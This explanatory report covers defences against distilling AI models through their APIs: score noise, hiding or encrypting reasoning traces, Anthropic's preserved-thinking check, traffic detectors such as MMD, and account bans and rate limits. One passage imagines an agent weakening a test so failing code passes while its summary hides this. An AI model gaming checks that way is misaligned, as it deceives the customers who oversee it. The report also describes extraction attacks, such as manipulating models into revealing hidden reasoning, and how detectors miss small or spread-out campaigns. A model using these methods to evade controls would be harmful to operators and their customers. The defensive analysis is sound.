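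They then trained three small Qwen students on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's answer scores for 12,042 exam questions. The columns show how much of its normal accuracy the teacher kept.

| Model | Before distillation | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | n/a | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Student, 0.5B | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Student, 1.5B | 59.0% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
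| Student, 3B | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the mildest noise setting, the largest student lost nothing. The strongest setting wiped out the gains of the two larger students, but the teacher lost almost 19 points. Few operators would impose such a loss on everyone, and Wang and colleagues intend the noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. A wrongly flagged customer keeps partial service instead of losing the account, though a customer who relies on full scores notices the damage well before one who reads only the top answer.

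Extractors can average this noise away too. In an image test, repeating each query 16 times raised the student from 50.0% to 60.4%, compared with 60.5% with no defence. When the noise depended only on the input, 16 repetitions left the student at 50.3%. An extractor can get around this by sending slightly different versions of the same input, but has to pay for each one.

### When the extractor needs only text

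Limiting the scores an API returns protects a model's parameters much better than it protects the model's abilities. The 2024 attack relies on numbers that an operator can withhold, so it fails if the API offers neither token probabilities nor logit bias.

A student model can learn abilities from another model's text alone. Sun and colleagues copied the ability to grade answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without token probabilities, using roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. Their students reached up to 73.3% accuracy at scoring single answers, 87.0% at comparing pairs and 71.6% at ranking lists.

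How much more an extractor would gain from scores than from labels alone depends on its queries. Tang and colleagues found a large gap for birds when the extractor sent general photographs. Wang and colleagues' extractor used images from the teacher's own dataset, and they report the same 60.5% for an undefended student whether it received scores or only labels. The exact match may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that labels are enough when the queries suit the task. An extractor who wants a language model's coding ability can send it coding problems.

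Caliber is of little use when an API returns only the answer, because its noise then has to make some answers wrong before it affects a student model. Wang and colleagues tested it on scores for a fixed set of answers and left free-form writing to future work.

Dropping token probabilities is still worthwhile if few customers use them, because it forces an extractor to collect more replies. It would have done little against the campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026, which targeted the models' hidden reasoning. To protect the text's content, an operator has to withhold some of it or change it, for example by altering how the model samples tokens.

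## Withholding the model's reasoning

For a model that reasons before it answers, the reasoning trace is usually the most useful text to withhold. A student model trained on the trace can learn a great deal from it, and most customers need only the answer.

### Why traces make good training data

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes how Claude works through a hard question. It restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons whatever doesn't hold up. One example in the guide asks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462:

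1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Suppose a model is asked a question about a pair of numbers, and the answer is 21. An extractor who collects only the question and the answer can train a student model to write "21" after this question, but that hardly helps the student with other pairs. If the extractor also has the model's working, the student trains on all of it. Each line is only a small step from the one before, so a small model can learn the steps and repeat them on other numbers.

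Traces are also long. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, 94% of the tokens the student trains on come from the reasoning. Some of that reasoning records mistakes and how the model detected them. Polished solutions leave these out, so a student trained only on them gets no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Extractors have made deliberate efforts to obtain models' reasoning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign. Reasoning written after the fact may differ from the original, but a student model can still train on it.

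### Full traces and summaries compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much worse a student does when it is trained on summaries instead of full traces. The reported scores from Anthropic's October 2026 comparison are 80.4% for a student trained on full traces and 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The test was SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix 500 real software problems. The gap of 43 problems is about three times the standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

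How much protection this represents depends on the student's score before distillation. If the student started at 40%, training on summaries produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement that training on full traces did, but if it started at 70%, the share was less than a fifth. In either case, a model that fixes 72% of the problems would be useful to a competitor.

OpenAI's comparison from November 2026 gave a similar result. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those given exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries. OpenAI is concerned that such skills are also useful for attacks. The students had a light round of reinforcement learning after imitating the traces or summaries, so the advantage of exact traces lasted through some further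 training. It may not last through more, since Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data from current APIs could improve a student as much as full hidden traces.

### Show, summarise, encrypt or keep

An operator can show the traces. Developers of models with freely downloadable weights do this and lose little, because anyone can already copy the weights. A company that has fine-tuned such a model and keeps the result private has more to lose, and it should check whether its inference software returns the trace by default. Google showed the traces of its Gemini models for a while and then hid them. According to the newsletter Interconnects, it probably did so for fear of distillation, and prominent early research on reasoning had been built on Gemini.

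A summary gives customers some idea of how the model reached its answer. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary while the first is still reasoning, which adds little delay, and no setting returns the raw trace. The operator pays for the second model and decides how much detail to keep. A summary can leave out most of the search for a bug that took an hour to find, but it may protect nothing when the problem is short. In the guide's example, the summary of Claude's reasoning about 1071 and 462 contains all three lines of the calculation.

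Encryption lets a customer's software store the model's reasoning without being able to read it. In a long task the model needs its own earlier reasoning, but many APIs rely on the customer's software to store the conversation and send it all back with each request. Anthropic therefore attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each reply. The customer's software returns the copy and the server decrypts it for the model, so the operator doesn't have to store anything. Encryption has not been sufficient protection, however. Willison (2026) reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that in August 2026 researchers recovered encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

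The operator can instead keep the traces on its own server and look them up when a conversation continues, so the customer never holds even an encrypted copy. But the operator then has to store traces for as long as customers might return, and the traces can contain private information that some customers won't want it to keep. The model also still has the old reasoning in its context when it writes the next reply, so an attacker can try to get the model to reveal it. OpenAI found that the people behind the campaign it disrupted in 2026 had manipulated interactions with the model, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

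A service that answers single questions can avoid all this by deleting the trace once the answer is complete. An operator who runs the inference software can do this with a few lines of code that remove everything between the markers enclosing the reasoning. Deletion has a greater downside in long tasks because the model has to redo its earlier reasoning.

An operator that rents a model has fewer decisions to make, since the provider may already hide the raw trace. The operator can still withhold the provider's summaries from its own users and keep the encrypted blocks on its own server, so they never reach a user's browser.

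### Preserved thinking, a worked example

Preserved thinking, Anthropic's system for protecting encrypted reasoning, is a good example of a retrofit because its check runs in the API and doesn't depend on the model's weights.

Each request to Claude contains a system prompt, a list of tools the model may use, the earlier messages, and the encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, which Anthropic calls thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, which is meant to stop extractors from exposing the reasoning by editing the rest of the request.

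Suppose a conversation has ten turns and the developer's software shortens a message in turn 4. Blocks before the edit still pass the check, but every block after it fails. The system prompt comes before everything else, so changing it makes all the blocks fail. Adding new messages at the end affects none of them.

An operator who wanted to build a similar check could use authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard technique that ties an encrypted text to other data:

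block = Encrypt(K, trace, prefix)

K is a secret key that never leaves the server, and the prefix is everything that came before the trace. Decryption succeeds only with the same key and exactly the same prefix, so the server can detect an edit without storing the conversation. The computation is negligible compared with running a language model.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages:

| Claude model | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
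|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation abuse among them. This spared established customers a sudden increase in errors, but on the four models in the second row, the check doesn't apply to an extractor who uses an older account or a stolen key to one.

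By default, a request that fails gets an error and no reply. Developers can choose to have the API remove the failing blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what was removed. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if someone edits that message. An error is more disruptive than automatic removal, but an honest developer learns at once that something needs fixing, whereas they may not notice that the model has lost its earlier reasoning if the API removes it automatically.

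Dropping the blocks also costs money. Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. Suppose Claude used 3,000 tokens to work out which file contains a bug. If the API drops that block, Claude may have to write much of the reasoning again, and the customer pays for it as output instead of paying for the original block as input on later turns. Dropping a block also disrupts prompt caching, because the server can reuse its earlier work only up to the point where the conversation changed.

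Anthropic also restricts thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 so that they work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. An extractor who loses an account therefore can't continue the same conversations in an unlinked one, and anyone who buys transcripts can't use the encrypted reasoning in them. The visible text is still as useful for training as before.

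Each model can also read the reasoning of only some other models. On Anthropic's own API, a customer who moves a conversation from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.2 keeps the earlier reasoning, but loses it when moving from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5. This is a drawback for services that send easy requests to a cheaper model. The API leaves out the reasoning blocks that the new model can't read, without returning an error or charging for them. The blocks become readable again if the conversation goes back to the first model.

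### What developers have to change

Software that only adds to a conversation needs no changes, and Anthropic's own applications handle the blocks themselves. Developers of agents, programs that let a model use tools over many steps, have to do most of the work because agents often rewrite the conversation history as they run.

Anthropic expects compaction to be the most common problem. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in, so the developer's software replaces old messages with a summary. That changes the text in front of every later thinking block. Anthropic now offers to do the compaction on its own servers, keeping the most recent turns word for word. It also lets developers add or remove tools partway through a conversation without editing earlier turns. Both features are in beta.

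Some agents also update the system prompt as they work, for example to insert the date or a reminder. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends sending such instructions as new messages instead. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, gives similar advice in its checklist for Fable 5.1. It suggests that developers who want to find edits in their transcripts tell the API to drop the failing blocks and log what it drops.

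Deleting sensitive material is harder to accommodate. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, tells customers who remove a password, personal data or malicious text from a conversation to remove every later thinking block as well. This makes sense because the model may have repeated the material in its reasoning, and the customer can't read the blocks to check. But a customer who deletes one line near the start of a long task loses nearly all the model's reasoning.

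In return, developers get cheaper and faster requests, because a history that never changes is easier to cache. A developer whose agent constantly rewrote its system prompt may pay less than before, although the savings don't cover the engineering time.

The check is the easy part of a defence like this. Anthropic also had to provide replacements for the edits it blocked, write migration guides and exempt existing accounts on some models. A smaller operator whose customers don't build agents could probably skip most of this extra work.

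### How much less extractors get

The 90 to 99% reduction that Anthropic announced in October is in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that this number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

An extractor who used to collect a billion tokens of reasoning would now get 100 million at one end of that range and 10 million at the other. At 3,000 tokens per trace, that is about 33,000 traces or 3,300. A student model might learn a good deal from 33,000 well-chosen traces.

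The count of reasoning tokens also leaves out everything else an extractor can collect. An extractor who gives up on traces can still collect answers, code and tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. The operator often can't hide tool calls because the customer's software has to carry them out. Anthropic's February report listed agentic coding and tool use among the main targets of the campaigns, and a record of which files Claude opened and what it changed is useful training material even without the reasoning. If extractors switched to collecting such records, the count would fall, but their student models' learning would not fall as much.

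It's also unclear how much of the reduction came from preserved thinking, because Anthropic added it to existing measures such as classifiers that check requests for distillation.

OpenAI's figures come from internal tests in which attackers tried to extract protected reasoning. O'Shei reports the table's first row, which compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both rows appear in DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese technology site. According to the brief, OpenAI used six attack models.

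| Reasoning under attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These results don't isolate the effect of a retrofit either. DoNews lists adversarial training, a structural defence, alongside input and output classifiers and the isolation of API sessions. The comparison is also between versions of the model that may differ in other ways.

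Still, the two rows hint that the API measures added protection of their own. A check on the conversation history can protect only reasoning that already exists when a request arrives, so the fall from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning the model had yet to write must have come from the training, the classifiers or other differences between the models. The success rate for reasoning from earlier requests fell much further, by a factor of 270 compared with about 25. The API measures could explain that difference, but the training may also have worked better on that kind of attack. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the same model with and without the API measures.

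An extractor who can make many attempts can still collect traces at very low success rates. A million attempts would yield 2,000 traces at a 0.2% success rate and 9,000 at 0.9%. A real campaign may do better or worse than six attack models did in a laboratory. The extractor would also have to keep accounts open through hundreds of thousands of failed attempts.

### What customers can no longer see

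O'Shei objects that these defences also prevent honest customers from seeing what their agents are doing. A reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, even though it isn't always a reliable account of why the model acted. Without the trace, a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices, and in the worst case the customer learns of the problem only after the agent has deleted something important.

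Customers also pay for text they can't read. Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning, whether it returns a summary or nothing, so customers can't check the bill by counting the tokens they see and have to trust the operator's count.

Summaries still give customers a partial view of the model's reasoning. A customer can request them with a single setting, and Anthropic says they keep the key ideas. Some Claude models also write brief updates between tool calls on what they have just found and what they will do next. The tool calls remain visible too, so a customer can see that an agent is about to delete a database without reading its reasoning, and can require a person's approval for commands like that.

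This reply is reasonable for routine supervision but weaker for the cases that worry O'Shei. Suppose an agent can't get a program to pass a test and weakens the test instead. The full trace might include "I can't fix this, so I'll relax the check," while a summary might read "Updated the test to match the new behaviour." Both describe the same edit, but only the full trace would alarm a reviewer. Since another model writes the summary, the customer depends on that model to pick out the sentence that matters.

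Another weakness of progress updates is that the model writes them for the person watching and can skip any of them. Anthropic notes that its models write fewer updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, when a customer would most want them. The API for its recent models also returns no reasoning text by default, so a developer who doesn't request it has none to review after an accident.

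Developers have also lost some help with ordinary debugging. On older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of each summary are more detailed, which Anthropic says is particularly helpful for refining prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarises from the first token.

More detailed summaries would help reviewers but also extractors, who receive the same text. An operator can partly avoid this conflict by reading the full traces itself. It could run a monitor on its own server and warn the customer when an agent's reasoning looks wrong, without sending the reasoning. It could also agree to decrypt a trace for a customer who is investigating an accident. Both arrangements require the customer to trust the operator, which may be difficult if the operator's model is at fault.

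Before choosing how detailed its reasoning summaries should be, an operator can test how much they hide from reviewers. It could collect agent runs that include known misbehaviour, give some reviewers the full traces and others the summaries, and compare how many problems each group catches. It could also train one student model on the summaries and another on the full traces, and compare them to estimate how much capability the summaries let a copier extract.

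## Detecting extraction and restricting accounts

Hiding scores and reasoning affects every customer. If an operator could recognise extractors, it could restrict only their accounts. But most of an extractor's requests look ordinary, so the operator has to combine evidence from single requests, each account's history and links between accounts.

### Requests, accounts and networks

A classifier trained to recognise extraction can check every request before the main model answers. It works best when the request asks for something the operator hides. Xu (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic's classifier has stopped requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. A classifier can do little about a request to fix a bug, because the text is the same whether the customer wants a working program or a training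 example.

An account's history shows how much the customer sends, how similar the requests are and whether they work through a subject systematically. For example, a request for a worked integral is probably homework unless the same account has asked for 40,000 of them. This evidence takes time to accumulate, and the extractor keeps every reply received in the meantime. The operator also has to store the prompts, or at least a numerical summary of them, which may conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

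Providers link accounts mostly through information outside the prompts. In the February campaigns, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Such links don't show that the accounts are doing anything wrong, since everyone at a university may share a few network addresses, and a company may pay for 500 accounts with one card. The evidence of extraction is much stronger if the linked accounts also send the same unusual requests.

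The campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026 would have been very hard to detect by examining accounts one at a time. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI traced the earliest activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. Those users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days, far below any volume limit that honest customers could tolerate.

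OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It banned accounts, improved its sign-up and infrastructure controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed a bug that had let users take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and have the model reveal it in another. The fix will probably help for longer than the bans, because it also works against accounts that OpenAI never found. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but it isn't sure that all the activity is related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

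### PRADA and SEAT

Most published detectors examine an account's history. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues designed in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measures the distance from each new image to the most similar earlier one and tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Ordinary photographs tend to produce roughly this distribution. An extractor who makes new images by altering old ones in fixed steps produces too many distances of the same size, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart far enough from the curve.

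SEAT (Zhang et al., 2021) flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar images. It uses an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding and gives similar images similar embeddings. SEAT counts two images as a similar pair if their embeddings nearly match.

In its original form, neither method works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both on queries from four published ways of extracting language models. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of extractors' streams, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of extractors. This makes sense because someone extracting a language model can take questions from existing collections and doesn't need to make small changes to earlier ones.

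The researchers then adapted both detectors to text. They gave each the same text embeddings, set its threshold using honest traffic, and made it flag batches of queries that were unusual in either direction, for example with too few similar pairs as well as too many. This last change alone raised SEAT's average detection rate by 44 percentage points and PRADA's by 30. The adapted SEAT caught every batch that came entirely from an extractor, but it also flagged 13.6% of honest batches.

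### Comparing traffic with a sample of honest traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues propose works on a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It compares the window with a reference sample of the operator's past honest traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = S(window, window) + S(reference, reference) − 2 · S(window, reference)

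Here S(A, B) is the average similarity between a query from A and a query from B, leaving out comparisons of a query with itself. The similarity of two queries is 1 when their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between the embeddings grows.

If the window contains the same mix of queries as the reference, all three averages are about equal. If each average is 0.40, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. An extractor who concentrates on one subject might send queries with an average similarity of 0.60 to each other but only 0.35 to the reference, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.30.

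To set the threshold, the operator repeatedly compares two honest batches and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. This requires no examples of extraction. When a new window arrives, the detector compares it with 20 reference batches and averages the results. Averaging removes some random variation, which probably explains why the false positive rate was well below the 5% one might expect from this threshold.

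The table shows the percentage of windows that each detector flagged, depending on how much of the window came from an extractor.

| Detector | Honest only | 5% extraction | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

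The MMD results are by far the best, but the 0.3% false alarm rate is a share of windows, not requests. A service with 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows and get around 20 false alarms daily, which a small team could investigate. However, each alarm covers 1,500 requests, possibly from hundreds of customers, and doesn't identify which of them, if any, are extracting the model. The rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from about six alarms in 2,100 honest windows, and many of the 2,100 shared queries.

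The detector needs a lot of traffic. Liu and colleagues also tried windows of 100 queries on five of the fourteen combinations of extractor and honest users, and detection at 10% extraction dropped from 93.6% to 4.8%. An account that sends four prompts provides too little data, and pooling such accounts helps only if the operator already has some reason to group them. If the operator checks the service's whole traffic instead, a campaign that sends 8,000 of 10 million daily prompts makes up 0.08% of it, far less than the smallest share in the tests.

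The reference sample also has to be free of extraction traffic. When extraction made up 1% of the reference, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When it made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because honest traffic no longer resembled the reference. An operator that has unknowingly served extractors for months may have a contaminated reference. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted sample and updating it cautiously.

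A more basic limitation is that MMD measures how unusual traffic is, not its purpose. In the medical tests, the honest queries were also about medicine, but a real hospital that sends only medical questions would look unusual beside a sample of all traffic to a general service. The operator could compare each customer with similar customers or with its own past traffic, although an account that has been extracting since its first day will match its own past. An older detector in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) also uses MMD, but compares each user's recent queries with the model's training data. That is sensible for a traffic-sign classifier, whose users should all be sending traffic signs, but a general language model's training data covers almost anything a customer might ask.

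### What happens when extraction is rare

A detector's false positive rate doesn't tell an operator how many of its alarms are false. That also depends on how common extraction is. If r is the share of requests that are extraction, d the share of extraction that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

d · r / (d · r + f · (1 − r))

Take a service with 10 million requests a day and a detector that catches 90% of extraction and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests.

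| | Extraction is 0.5% of traffic | Extraction is 0.01% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 45,000 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,950 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 8% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic is honest in both cases. But in the second case, more than 90% of the flags are wrong. For about 80% of flags to be right again, the detector would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.002%, or one honest request in 44,000.

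Given these numbers, banning an account for a single flag is hard to justify. If 82% of flags are correct, nearly one ban in five would hit an honest customer, and if only 8% are correct, most bans would. Refusing only the flagged request is much milder, but heavy users would still notice it. If errors occurred at random, an agent that sends 200 requests to finish a task would have an 18% chance of at least one refusal, and a refusal partway through can ruin a long task.

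Reviewing every flag by hand isn't practical either. If a reviewer can check 200 a day, the service needs 275 reviewers in the first case and 55 in the second, where each reviewer finds about 17 correct flags among the 200. People who see that many false alarms start to dismiss correct flags too. Checking a random sample of a few hundred flags each week takes little staff time. It gives the operator an estimate of how many flags are correct, and therefore of how severe an automatic response can be.

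Counting flags per account helps much more. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests a day gets one false flag on average, while an extractor who sends the same number gets about 900. False flags are not independent, however. If they were, an honest account of that size would reach ten flags on only one day in nine million. But an accountant whose prompts happen to resemble extraction will be flagged repeatedly, and ten flags then mean little more than one. The reviewer should check whether the flagged requests differ from each other or repeat one misunderstood request. An extractor who sends four prompts per account stays below any such threshold, so the operator has to count flags across linked accounts instead.

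### Anthropic's classifier, charges and bans

By October 2026, Anthropic was running a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models. Xu reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of the company's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. In the usual two-stage design, a fast classifier screens every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only the requests the first one flags. Suppose the fast classifier flags 95% of extraction requests and 2% of honest ones, and the slower classifier confirms 95% of the extraction requests and 4% of the honest ones it receives. Together they catch 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flag 0.08% of honest ones. In the 0.5% example, the slower classifier would examine only about 250,000 of the 10 million requests.

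A provider can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would send suspected distillation requests for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the customer. Anthropic had previously altered the answers without notice, and it apologised after researchers objected. An honest customer who is told about the switch can rephrase the request, go elsewhere or complain. However, an extractor can use the same notice to learn which requests trigger the classifier, and WinBuzzer adds that false positives may increase while the classifiers improve.

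Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Without the charge, an extractor can try thousands of variations and pay only for those that work. If the classifier blocks 90% of attempts and a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, each success costs ten times the normal price. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the charge adds about 0.1% to the average honest customer's bill, but it adds more for customers whose work repeatedly triggers the classifier, and they pay for answers they never get. An operator could refund blocked requests after a successful appeal.

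Xu also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. Banning accounts quickly matters more than banning many, because the fewer replies an extractor gets from each account, the more each reply costs. If a new account costs $20, it adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each reply if it lasts for 10,000 replies, but 20 cents if it lasts for 100, which may be more than the reply itself costs.

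Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $5 million. Anthropic admits that companies in the industry have an incentive to accept this traffic, because defences are expensive and extractors are paying customers. It also wants other companies to adopt similar defences, since an extractor who meets resistance at one can move to another. Both points are fair, though Anthropic would benefit if its competitors turned away the same kind of revenue.

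### How often bans are wrong

OpenAI bans accounts at a similar scale. According to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), OpenAI said in a November post that it bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that the number rose markedly over the summer. OpenAI removes whole networks at once, which makes sense when accounts are cheap and the operator can shift traffic to any that remain. But one mistaken link between accounts can then lead OpenAI to ban many honest ones.

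There are no good figures for how many of these bans are mistakes. The closest are Anthropic's, which cover bans for every reason. *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. About 4% of appeals therefore succeeded, and 0.14% of bans were reversed. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.14%, since many honest people will not bother to appeal, but it could be lower than 4%, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025.

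Complaints show how mistaken bans harm customers, even if they can't show how common the mistakes are. Jiqizhixin (2026), another Chinese technology outlet, described a wave of bans at OpenAI on 8 November. Most reports came from people who had resold access, shared accounts or used student discounts, but some said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans at the time. In an earlier case unrelated to distillation, a security researcher waited 11 days for OpenAI to reverse a ban and apologise. A customer banned by mistake loses conversation history and half-finished projects, and may miss a deadline.

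*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) discusses a case closer to extraction. On 24 November an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models but ran automated benchmarks every time it changed its AI settings, to check that its product still answered correctly. The poster never published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later, so the story may be incomplete or untrue. But the explanation is plausible, because both benchmarking and extraction involve sending many similar prompts automatically and storing all the replies.

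Whatever happened in that case, 24 hours is a short time for a customer to prove it did nothing wrong. It would be fairer to restrict the account at once, tell the customer roughly what looked suspicious, and allow about a week for a reply before banning the account. The customer could show the test code and its change history, or logs of which process sent which requests. Cornelißen recommends keeping such logs and using separate API keys for production, tests and benchmarks, so that a company can trace unusual traffic and switch off only the key it came from.

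Several people in the forum suspected a leaked key. Customers most often expose keys by accident, in public code repositories, app packages, software containers or chatbots. Anthropic's commercial terms make the key's owner responsible for whatever a thief does with it. An operator that finds extraction on an established account should therefore consider theft first, especially if the traffic suddenly looks different from the customer's normal work. If the key was stolen, replacing it stops the extraction and lets the customer keep using the service.

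### Rate limits, identity checks and proof of work

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) recommend that American AI developers detect anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, subtly alter their responses to suspected extractors, and share intelligence with each other. The advisory names three signals to monitor: the ratio of an account's subscription cost to its usage, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. The first is a signal because extractors buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

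All of these signals have innocent explanations. A start-up can go from no usage to its full allowance on the day its product launches. A researcher may test a model on 10,000 questions in one night and then send nothing for a month. Developers who leave coding agents running get far more usage from a subscription than the average customer. The signals are useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but automatically restricting accounts because of them would hurt the customers who depend on the service most.

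A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. The operator can add one easily, without judging anyone's intentions. A low starting limit that rises as the account builds up a history slows down a new extractor and does little harm to someone trying out the service. It does burden new customers with large, urgent needs, so the operator should have a quick way to grant exceptions. A researcher, for example, might register a benchmark's size and dates in advance.

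Identity checks make accounts more expensive to create and banned people easier to recognise. Anthropic tightened its checks after the February campaigns. OpenAI took a simpler approach around 2 November, when, according to Jiqizhixin, it began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. This catches crude account farms without asking anyone for documents, although families and small offices may exceed the limit. Full checks are harder on honest users, because a new company has few records to show, an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and some people have good reasons not to hand over a passport.

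Customers who identify themselves honestly may still use a model in ways its operator doesn't permit. Interconnects describes distillation from closed models as a long-standing grey area, and its author's institute, Ai2, trained its open Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed ones. Some operators permit certain kinds of distillation, and CNAS notes that OpenAI and others offer enterprise customers tools for it. A detector can't tell authorised from unauthorised distillation by its traffic, so the operator needs a record of who has permission, and for which models.

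Proof of work requires computing time from customers instead of money or documents. Before a customer's software can read a reply, it has to solve a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check, such as finding a number whose hash (a scrambled string of bits computed from it) begins with k zeros. This takes about 2^k guesses on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. In the calibrated version, the operator makes the puzzle harder for queries that would reveal more about the model. Honest customers with ordinary queries get easy puzzles, while an extractor's puzzles get harder as they collect more replies.

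This approach refuses nobody, and a false positive causes only a delay. But it suits a language model service poorly. The operator has to measure how much a query reveals, which for free-form text is nearly the same problem as detecting extraction. The delay is also longest for people with slow machines. A puzzle with 30 zeros needs about a billion guesses, which takes nearly two minutes on a laptop that makes 10 million a second and a tenth of a second on specialised hardware that makes 10 billion. A laboratory that can afford to train a large model can afford that hardware, while an independent researcher has to wait. A paid API already charges for every query, so raising the price is simpler than asking customers to waste electricity. Proof of work is more attractive for a free service that doesn't want to collect payment details.

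### Resellers and large pools of accounts

Limits on individual accounts are much less effective when an extractor has thousands of them. Cornelißen cites a peak of nearly 3 million requests a day in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A single proxy network in the February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Spread over 20,000 accounts, 3 million requests a day is 150 per account, which a developer with a coding agent can use in a morning. If the operator cut everyone's limit to 75 requests a day, the extractor would need 40,000 accounts to maintain that volume, and the developer would reach the limit by mid-morning.

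Bans have a similar weakness, because the network replaces each account it loses. They work only if they raise the cost of accounts faster than the network can bring in money or data. This is a reason to look for what the accounts share, such as a payment source, a sign-up method or a supplier of stolen keys, since removing it affects all of them.

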